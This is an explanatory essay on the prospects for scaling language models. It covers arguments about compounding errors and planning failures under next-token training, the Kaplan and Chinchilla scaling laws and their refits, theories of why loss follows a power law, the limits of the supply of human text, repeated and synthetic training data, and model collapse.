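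Some differences between models are harmless. In an example from *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), one model of a scene stores a red block in the first slot and a blue block in the second, and another model does the reverse. Both make the same predictions and decisions, so there is no point in asking which is right. Varied training text also helps, because the misspellings, jokes and hypothetical cases on the web leave fewer kinds of prompt that are new to a model.

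A low loss does not constrain all of a model's internal states. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that even an optimal predictor can have internal states that differ in ways that don't affect its next-token prediction, and that training does not stop these differences from drifting. This matters for models that reason by feeding their internal states back into themselves without writing out a chain of thought, because predicting text well does not show that this hidden reasoning is sound.

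### Compounding errors

LeCun's theoretical objection concerns long answers. In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01 and n is 1,000, (1 − e)^n is about 0.00004. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and he made the same case in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

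The algebra in LeCun's error-compounding argument is right, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the argument assumes errors are equally likely at every token, independent of one another and impossible to recover from. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called independence a strong assumption. The chance of error also varies from token to token, since many tokens are almost determined by those before them.

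The ability to recover from errors makes the most difference. Miranda suggests treating the model as either on track or off track, with some chance of getting back on track. Suppose that at each token it has a 0.01 probability of going off track if it is on, and a 0.10 probability of returning if it is off. The probability that it is on track then settles at 0.10/0.11, or about 91%, and is about the same at token 1,000 as at token 100. A model can recover by noticing a wrong step in its chain of thought and redoing it.

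When every step has to be right, a checker can keep errors from accumulating. If a model gets each step of a 100-step proof right 90% of the time, its chance of completing the proof without help is about 0.003%. If a proof-checking program rejects every wrong step and the model gets five independent attempts at each, the chance rises to 99.9%. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the benefit would be smaller. Many subjects also have no such checker.

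A better version of LeCun's argument drops the assumption that mistakes are independent. After a mistake, the model is continuing text unlike its training data, so further mistakes become more likely. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* replies that unfamiliar text need not be incoherent or false. This is true, but it doesn't show how often models recover. Cao and Vempala's theorem doesn't help here because it assumes that each stretch starts from genuine text. RL might help, since the model practises on text it wrote itself, including its mistakes.

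Scaling could still improve long answers even under LeCun's formula. If training lowers e, the chance of an error on each token, from 0.01 to 0.0001, the chance of a correct 1,000-token answer rises to about 90%.

### The path-finding task

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) raises a more serious problem. LeCun's formula describes a model that has learned to predict well but then makes an error. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task in which next-token training fails to teach the model the right prediction in the first place.

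Next-token training goes wrong on a path-finding task. The model receives a map of several paths from one starting point, written as a shuffled list of links, and must write out the path to a given goal. For example, the links might be 1→8, 7→3, 12→5, 9→1, 7→9 and 3→12, with 7 as the start and 8 as the goal. The answer is 7, 9, 1, 8, which is easy to find by working backwards because only one link leads to 8, only one leads to 1, and so on.

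1. During training, the model predicts each number in the answer with the correct earlier numbers in front of it.
2. To predict the 1, it only has to find the link that begins with 9. To predict the final 8, it finds the link that begins with 1. It can ignore the goal.
3. Training finds this shortcut quickly, and those numbers then have nothing more to teach.
4. The only hard choice left is between 3 and 9, straight after the start. To make it reliably, the model has to trace the whole path back from the goal.

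Adding one column correctly lowered the loss in the long sum, but tracing part of the path does not lower it here. If a network had to combine five operations and had ten candidates for each, it would face 100,000 combinations with no sign that it was getting closer.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, another type of network, on 200,000 maps. The models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new maps of the same shape with d paths, they were right about 1/d of the time, no better than guessing. When given a wrong first step, they nearly always followed the wrong path to its end, which confirmed that they were using the shortcut. Models trained to write the path backwards did far better, which showed that the networks could represent a solution. Hiding the correct earlier numbers during training also worked on some of the easier maps.

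In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy on maps with two paths, however many examples they used. Training the model to predict two tokens ahead instead of one raised accuracy to 100% with half a million examples. With next-token training, the loss levels off even though the text fully determines the answer. An early plateau like this would count against the bet on scaling if it were common in ordinary text.

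Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that this failure of next-token training is unlikely to be common. He made the task learnable with small changes, such as masking some of the earlier numbers, mixing maps of different sizes, or sometimes choosing a goal partway along a path. Each change lets the model learn part of the search before it has to do the whole. Ordinary text also mixes easy and hard versions of a problem, so it should offer similar help. But none of these changes kept working as the maps grew, and he tried no more than five paths of 15 points.

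Huang and colleagues' other results suggest that the failure depends on the task. When the path branched at every point, so that the shortcut no longer worked, next-token training began to succeed and improved with more data and larger models. Training models to predict several tokens still worked better in most settings. On a logic puzzle that required planning the whole answer in advance, a model trained to predict seven tokens ahead scored 87%, while a model trained on next-token prediction scored 10%.

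Models trained on ordinary text look ahead to some extent. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes probes that found information about tokens two or three places ahead in the middle layers of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Planning a novel requires looking much further ahead, and Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that next-token training teaches this badly. A writer may choose the backstory before the opening conflict, but the conflict comes first in the text, so a model can learn to continue from it without learning how to plan it.

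### What pretraining leaves for RL

A pretrained model can be useful even if its first answer is wrong. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of being correct, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one correct solution, and RL can then make such solutions more likely. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this property coverage. A model has good coverage if good responses are seldom many times less likely under the model than under the training data distribution.

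Average loss can be a poor guide to coverage. If a model gives zero probability to something that happens once in a million cases, its expected loss is infinite even though it rarely fails. In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, Chen and colleagues found that average prediction kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse. They also prove that next-token training tends to improve coverage, and can do so faster than it improves the loss. This supports relying on pretraining plus RL, but the proof assumes that the training data already contain good responses with reasonable probability, so it does not guarantee the same improvement for solutions unlike anything people have written.

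Theory therefore shows only that the objective permits understanding-like behaviour, except on problems that no feasible computation can solve. It can't show whether training that developers can afford will produce that behaviour. That depends on how much of ordinary text is like the long sum, where each part of the solution lowers the loss, rather than the map, where the loss falls only once the model has the whole solution.

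## How loss falls in controlled training runs

Researchers can't work out from theory how much of ordinary text a model can learn step by step, but they can measure how fast its loss falls. They train many small models, fit a curve to the losses, and use it to predict the losses of models that nobody has trained yet. These experiments test the second claim that the bet on scaling depends on, that loss keeps falling as parameters, text and compute grow.

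### The first scaling laws

A company can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it has to choose the numbers of parameters and tokens in advance. The usual solution is to extrapolate from models with fewer parameters or less training text (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*). A researcher trains a few dozen of these and measures each one's loss on held-out text. If doubling the number of parameters always multiplies the loss by the same factor, a plot of loss against parameters is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. This is a power law, and the line's slope gives its exponent. The researcher then extends the line to the planned size.

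In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues fitted such lines to transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. For models with plenty of text they found

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Doubling the text lowered the loss by about 6% when text was the limit, and doubling the compute lowered it by about 3%. The proportions of the network hardly mattered: at a fixed size, a 40-fold change in the ratio of width to depth moved the loss by only a few per cent. On other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell in parallel.

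Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about five times as large and use only about twice the text. Developers did train very large models on fairly little text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

The 2020 formulas set no lower limit on loss, so they must fail somewhere, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated where. Because their recipe adds training text slowly as compute grows, the compute formula eventually predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows. The two meet at a loss of about 1.7, with roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 8.6 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten. Llama 3.1 405B used about 40 times that much compute, but it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its developers were not following the recipe that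 produces the contradiction.

### Chinchilla

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind concluded that the large models of the day had been trained on far too little text. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed a compute budget and trained models of different sizes on as much text as it allowed. The smallest models lacked capacity and the largest were trained on too little text, so loss was lowest at an intermediate size. They repeated this for nine budgets and tracked how that size changed with the budget.

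All three methods led to nearly the same recommendation, to increase parameters and text in about equal proportion. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 3.2 times as large and trained on 3.2 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by using roughly Gopher's training compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 kinds of text they compared. The run used about 190 times as much compute as the largest of the nine compute budgets, so the recommendation held up well beyond the range it was based on. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser, the program that adjusts the parameters, so its lower loss can't all be attributed to the extra text.

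Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Kaplan and colleagues' different answer to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters and normally falls over the course of a run. The earlier team had used one schedule for runs of every length. Partway through a long schedule the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than it would be in a short run with a schedule matched to its length. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of the earlier models were very small, and that the line curves slightly as models grow.

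A simpler explanation, that the 2020 study left the embedding table out of its parameter count, has since gained experimental support. One of the study's small models, with two layers and a width of 128, had about 390,000 parameters outside the table and 6.4 million in it. In its 1.5-billion-parameter model, the table adds only about 5%. Leaving out the table therefore makes model size appear to grow about 3,750-fold between the two models, when the full count grows only about 230-fold. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* reports experiments on tiny models in which changing the count was enough to reproduce each team's result, but changing the schedules was not. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, also reproduced the discrepancy by changing the count.

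### The formula and its floor

Hoffmann and colleagues' third method was to fit one formula to all their runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an ideal predictor that knew the true probability of every next token. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) didn't have the original data, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* they recovered 240 runs from a published chart, reading each loss from the colour of its point. The 2022 constants fitted these points badly and implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had 20 and the 2022 study's other two methods agreed with 20. The reported uncertainty was so small that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.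 A lead author on the 2022 study confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β in print had made the fit worse.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |

The refit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which supports the main advice. But its loss floor is higher, which leaves less loss for scaling to remove.

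### What ten times the compute buys

For Chinchilla, the 2022 constants give

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The table continues the calculation, splitting each increase in compute evenly between parameters and text.

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
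| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.026 | 0.062 | 1.78 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.072. This is less than 4% of the total loss, most of which is the floor, but 29% of the part above the floor. On a page of 1,000 tokens, a loss lower by 0.072 per token makes the correct text about 10³¹ times as probable.

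The drop is about 0.10 bits per token. Learning to add the four long numbers in the earlier example saved 0.00001 bits per token, so the drop could include 10,000 abilities as rare as that one. It could equally come from slightly better guesses about common words. Kaplan and colleagues compared falling loss to economic growth, which is a smooth total that doesn't show which inventions produced it.

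Each equal drop in loss takes much more compute than the last. With the 2022 constants, lowering Chinchilla's loss by 0.072 takes ten times the compute. A second drop of that size requires multiplying compute by another 35, and a third by another 3,500. A fourth would take the loss below 1.69, which the formula rules out. With the refitted constants, Chinchilla has only 0.16 of removable loss instead of 0.25, and ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 0.053. Scaling can therefore stop being worth the money even while loss falls as the law predicts, unless ability grows much faster than loss falls.

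### Why a power law?

There are several explanations of why the loss follows a power law, and they differ on what would make the curve bend.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) attribute the power-law fall in loss to differences in how often skills are useful. They assume that prediction depends on many separate skills and facts, and that a model learns the most often useful ones first. If the k-th skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), then after a model has learned the first n skills, the ones it lacks add a loss proportional to n^−α. If every skill also takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the loss above the floor falls as N^−α. They tested this on an artificial task made of 500 puzzles, some of which appeared more often than others. The average loss fell smoothly even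 though the networks learned each puzzle suddenly.

Real language models fit this theory less neatly. In Pythia, a family of open models, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. The largest model tested was also off the line that the six smaller ones followed. If the exponent for parameters is α, the theory predicts that the exponent for data is α/(α + 1), which is always smaller. That is close to the 2022 constants (0.25 predicted, 0.28 fitted), but in the refit the data exponent is larger than the parameter exponent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that people often wouldn't recognise the skills this method finds as skills, and that the theory usually treats skills as independent even though some build on others.

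If Michaud and colleagues are right, the loss keeps falling as long as the text contains ever rarer skills and the model sees enough examples of each. The loss curve would bend down towards its floor sooner if there were no rarer skills left to learn. It would flatten early if developers ran out of new text because, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, repeating old text adds no new rare skills.

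Sharma and Kaplan (2020) give another explanation, based on geometry, in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. They treat everything relevant to predicting the next token as a surface with d dimensions. A network with N parameters divides the surface into about N patches and fits a simple function on each.

1. The width of a patch shrinks as N^(−1/d).
2. The error within a patch shrinks as the square of its width.
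3. The loss above the floor shrinks as the square of the error, and therefore as N^(−4/d).

An exponent of 0.076 corresponds to about 53 dimensions. Halving the width of the patches then takes 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) times as many parameters, which would explain why the line stays straight over such a long range. However, the theory matches real models only loosely. Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 dimensions in GPT-type models, and their theory then gives only a lower bound on the exponent. They suggest the surface may be like a pancake, with a thickness that only very large models can resolve. Models that large would have more dimensions to divide up, so their loss would fall more slowly as they grew.

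A third possible mechanism is crowding inside the network. A network represents each token or concept as a direction in a space whose number of dimensions is the network's width, m. Only m directions can all be at right angles to one another, but a model a few thousand dimensions wide has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, so the directions overlap and the concepts interfere with one another. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, show that the typical squared overlap is about 1/m, so doubling the width should halve the part of the loss caused by this interference. In four families of open models, they found that this part fell as m^−0.91, close to the predicted m^−1.

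Liu and colleagues write that scaling width "is reaching its limits" because making models wider has become inefficient. They expect depth to matter more in models above 70 billion parameters. In the later *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu argues that additional layers reduce the loss mainly by averaging out errors. The loss curve could therefore bend for width without bending for model size as a whole.

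The most precise prediction so far is for text, from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, argues that more training text lets a model use words further back. They measured how fast correlations between tokens fade with distance, and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. They predicted the data exponent from these two numbers alone, and the prediction closely matched the training runs. They tested it only on small models, with one dataset of simple stories and one of Wikipedia articles. If either statistic followed a different pattern at longer distances, the exponent should change too.

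None of these explanations can account for every power law. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points. The data contained no power laws, but the loss still followed one. A model only has to learn a table of probabilities to predict such a walk well, so a smooth scaling curve is not by itself evidence that a model is learning anything like understanding.

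### Better data and better recipes

A scaling law describes one training recipe and one kind of text, and both have improved. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure the two improvements separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published recipe (the network's design and training settings) and a public dataset. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Losses on different datasets can't be meaningfully compared, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

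In training runs of 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, so a model needed about a twelfth of the compute to reach the same score. Better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, and adding their effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, six years of open research made these small runs about 44 times as efficient.

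The 2019 dataset contained only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 datasets come from scrapes of the whole web, and their makers filter them, for example with a classifier trained to pick text that improves a model's performance. Some of the twelvefold gain may therefore come from text that resembles the benchmark questions. A gain of that kind would help less on unfamiliar problems, and the experiment did not test for it.

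Patel and Han doubt that the split holds at larger scales. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, but a large one may be able to learn something from nearly all of it. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a long run would have to repeat it. They think the figure of 3.7 understates the value of the recipes, whose main contribution was to make very large runs possible. As models grow, updates can become unstable, memory can run out and training can become too slow to finish. Much of the research on recipes went into solving these problems.

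### From small runs to frontier models

Llama 3.1 405B used about 3.6 million times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs, and 12,000 times as much as the largest of Hoffmann and colleagues' nine budgets. Formulas fitted to small runs become less accurate when extrapolated that far. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a revised formula, reports that on one collection of runs the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The choice of formula also matters, since Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the loss floor can make the estimated exponent less than half its true value.

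Frontier developers also train models differently from most scaling studies. They often use far more text than Chinchilla's ratio recommends, up to 100 times as much according to Patel and Han, because a smaller model is cheaper to use afterwards. A formula fitted at one ratio of tokens to parameters can predict loss poorly at others. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula, when fitted only to runs with a single ratio, explained 78% of the variation in loss at other ratios, and Kaplan and colleagues' formula explained 50%. A company can avoid much of this error by including a wide range of ratios in its small runs.

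Small runs can also mislead a company about which improvements are worth adopting. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A researcher who tested it only at the smaller scale might well discard it. A company could also make the opposite mistake and keep a filter for training text that helps a small model but leaves a large one with too little data.

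The floor, E, is especially hard to estimate from small runs. With the 2022 constants, a model with 70 million parameters trained on 5 billion tokens has a predicted loss of about 3.35, roughly twice the floor, so the estimate of E depends heavily on the formula having the right shape. The two published estimates of E differ by 0.12. This difference hardly matters for predicting the loss of another small model, but it is larger than the reduction in loss that a model like Chinchilla would get from ten times the compute.

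## Whether text, chips, power and money will last

A scaling law can't predict whether developers will be able to get the text and compute that further scaling requires. Sutskever stressed the limits of text, which people write far more slowly than companies build data centres.

### The stock of human text

The most widely used estimate is that of Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI that the team rewrote with new figures in 2024. They started with the pages that search engines index. Google's index holds about 250 billion, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

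250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The number of pages is the least certain of these figures and could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. When the team let all three figures vary, the median estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 3% of the median number of tokens.

| Source | Estimated stock, in trillions of tokens |
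|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 |
| Indexed web | 510 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 |
| Images, converted to tokens | 300 |
| Video, converted to tokens | 1,350 |

Much of this text isn't worth training on. From experiments in filtering web text, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that 10% to 40% would be usable once duplicates were gone. But a model can learn from the same page more than once, so they multiplied the stock by up to five. In a summary under the same title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

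Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly another 1,000 trillion tokens. Training on private messages would be a grave breach of privacy, and the companies that hold them compete with one another. Even all of this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying people to write wouldn't help much either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

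### When it would run out

To date the shortage, Villalobos and colleagues projected how much text the largest training runs would use. One projection continued the past growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year. The other started from projected compute, C, and assumed Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. Since C is 6ND, the number of tokens is then

D = √(20C/6)

If the two projections are weighted equally, the largest training run would need the whole effective stock of text in 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. That run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, for which the formula gives 408 trillion tokens. Developers who trained smaller models on more text would reach that limit sooner, by 2027 if they used five times as many tokens per parameter.

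Epoch AI's 2022 projection that high-quality text would run out in about 2024 has already failed. The team had counted some 10 trillion tokens of such text, roughly half from the web and half from sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, which made the estimate five times as large. They also found that text can be reused in training, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The amount of text in the world hardly changed in the meantime, but researchers learned to use more of it, and they may do so again.

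The 2028 date also depends on compute growing as fast as projected. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, a five-hundredth of the 5 × 10²⁸ in the forecast. If compute grew fourfold a year, a developer at that level would need four and a half years to reach the forecast figure. Other companies may use much more compute than Anthropic, but for a developer in its position the stock of text would last into the 2030s, unless the developer used far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla.

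Over a longer period, the problem is that compute grows much faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 1.03 times a year and that of pretraining compute at 4 times. At those rates, compute grows 1,024-fold in five years. Balanced scaling then calls for √1,024, or 32, times as many tokens, but the supply grows only 1.16-fold, which leaves developers short by a factor of about 28. The growth rate for web text is uncertain. Villalobos and colleagues allowed anything from no growth to 10% a year, partly because Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade. Even at 10% a year, the gap would be 20-fold.

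The need for text is growing faster than the supply, but there is no shortage yet because developers began with more text than they needed. The effective stock of text in 2024 was about 20 times what Llama 3.1 405B used. If compute quadruples each year, the need for text doubles, and with supply growing by 3% a year that margin would last about four and a half years. If a shortage of chips slowed the growth in compute to a doubling each year, the margin would last more than nine years.

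According to the loss formula, running out of new text would prevent only a small further reduction in loss. With its 2022 constants, the formula attributes 0.163 of Chinchilla's loss to limited text, but only 0.036 of the loss of a model trained on 300 trillion tokens, or about 0.010 with the refitted constants. Unlimited fresh text of the same kind could lower the second model's loss by no more than that. Villalobos and colleagues also calculate that developers could keep enlarging their models on the same text, and gain as much as from another hundredfold increase in balanced compute, before the benefit levelled off. I would not take too much comfort from these small numbers, because the long sum showed how little a rare ability changes the average loss.

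### Reading the same text again

The allowance for repetition in Epoch AI's estimate comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters, on varying amounts of unique text. The largest model made four passes over 44 billion tokens and finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model after a single pass over 178 billion. They then fitted a formula that converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

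D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

Here U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. Four passes over a text help a model as much as one pass over fresh text 3.7 times as long. For 16 passes the figure is 10.5 times, and it never exceeds 16 times, however many passes the model makes.

A half-per-cent difference in loss matters more as models approach the floor. On a loss of 1.8 it is 0.009, a quarter of the reduction the loss formula predicts from increasing compute from 100 to 1,000 times Chinchilla's.

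A more serious defect in the formula for repeats is that the loss it predicts can level off but never rise. A model that sees the same text too often overfits, meaning it starts to memorise the wording and gets worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise partway through runs with 44 passes, and acknowledged that their formula greatly underestimates the final loss in such cases.

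Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats more directly. For each size of model they trained on several amounts of fresh text, and then looked up how much fresh text gave the same loss as a run with repeats. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one at about

2.7 (D/N)^0.24 passes

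where D counts all the tokens processed, repeats included. At 20 tokens per parameter this is 5.5 passes, and at 300 it is between 10 and 11. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula puts the same halfway point at about 25 passes, whatever the ratio.

Chai and Xiong also found that adding compute eventually stops helping when the text is fixed. With 500 million unique tokens, their fitted curve reached its lowest loss with a 164-million-parameter model and 5.3 passes over the text. Beyond that point, more compute raised the loss, however they divided it between parameters and passes within the range they tested.

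These results don't conflict over four passes, which Chai and Xiong's own formula makes nearly free under the conditions of the 2023 experiment. They diverge at higher counts, and much of the disagreement among such studies comes from what the experimenters held fixed. In Chai and Xiong's runs, the cost of repetition depended on

(R_total − 1) × N/U

where R_total is the total number of passes. If the text stays the same and the model grows, this quantity grows too. With a billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to fewer than 4 for one of 2 billion. If the unique text grew along with the model, the best number stayed close to four on ordinary web pages. Someone who asks whether large models tolerate repetition worse than small ones can get either answer.

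Developers also have to decide whether to spend extra compute on more passes over the same text or on a larger model. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) added an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla formula. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gave an optimum of 950 million parameters and seven passes, while the new formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one predicted text better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3.

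How a developer repeats text also matters. Chai and Xiong got much worse results when they showed the model each portion of text several times in a row than when they returned to it on later passes. Repeating computer code worked less well than repeating books. A developer short of one kind of text can also mix it with another kind. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) mixed scarce text into plentiful fresh text, such as a little German into English, and got the best results by repeating the scarce text up to 15 or 20 times. This is probably closer to the situation of a large developer, which has few excellent textbooks but many web pages.

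### Spending compute to save text

The 2023 experiments made little use of remedies for overfitting. One remedy is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and so makes a network less likely to memorise its training data. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text and looked for the lowest loss they could reach with unlimited compute. With the usual weight decay, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one. With about 30 times as much weight decay, the loss kept falling as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

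They did better still with ensembles, training several copies of a model from different random starting points, with the text in a different order for each, and averaging the predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters together reached a lower loss than the limit for a single model of any size. They estimated that the loss would fall to 3.17 as the number and size of the models grew without limit. The ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

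The 5.17-fold data saving is an extrapolation to a system nobody can build. The best ensemble actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75, and a single model of that size reduced it by a factor of 2.09. Even the single model's eight passes through the 200 million tokens took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is more than 1,000 times the roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁶ that a model of Chinchilla's proportions would use to go through them once. Compute that grew fourfold a year would increase by about that factor in five years.

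These savings add to the gain from repetition, because Kim and colleagues' baseline recipe already repeats its text. If four passes over the text are equivalent to having 3.7 times as much, and the other methods cut the text needed by a factor of 3.75 to 5.17, together they stretch the supply 14 to 19 times. That covers half to two-thirds of the 28-fold gap. Small additions may help too. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* reports that, when strong weight decay was already in use, hiding random words in the input during part of the training was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

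A different type of model might not need these remedies. A diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage, while an ordinary model only predicts the next one. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, estimate from a fitted curve that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before its loss rose. In a single pass, though, diffusion models need two to five times as much text as ordinary ones. Their advantage with scarce text may also be due in large part to comparisons with ordinary models that had too little weight decay. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* reports a loss of 3.60 for a diffusion model and 3.88 for an ordinary one with the usual weight decay. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42,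 which left little difference between them.

All these models are small. The largest, in the diffusion study, had about 11 billion parameters, less than a thirtieth as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and most of the newer studies went no higher than 2 billion. Kim and colleagues used 200 million training tokens, a 75,000th as many as Llama. The savings held up when they repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, which is encouraging, but savings that shrank slowly with scale would look much the same over so short a range.

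### Text written by models

Models can also write text to train on. OpenAI's models reportedly produced about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or some 36 trillion a year. Unlike human writing, this synthetic data grows with compute. Its usefulness depends on whether a model can learn anything from it.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested the worst case. They further trained a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a data set of the same size, trained the next model on that data set, and repeated the process. Later models were worse at predicting real articles. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with more architecture, while the fifth-generation model wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

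Shumailov and colleagues call this model collapse, and it begins with the loss of rare things. If one page in a million mentions some fact and a model writes a million pages, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it, even if the model has learned its frequency perfectly. The next model then cannot learn the fact. Errors in the models speed up the decline.

Shumailov and colleagues discarded the human text after the first round, which a developer has no reason to do. When they kept a random 10% of it in each generation, the decline was minor. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared discarding earlier text with keeping all of it. They trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. The loss rose from one generation to the next when each model's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level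 or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

They also proved a version of this for a much simpler model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, new data make up a shrinking share of the whole, and the i-th generation adds only 1/i² as much error as the first. The total therefore never exceeds about 1.64 times the error added by the first generation (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …).

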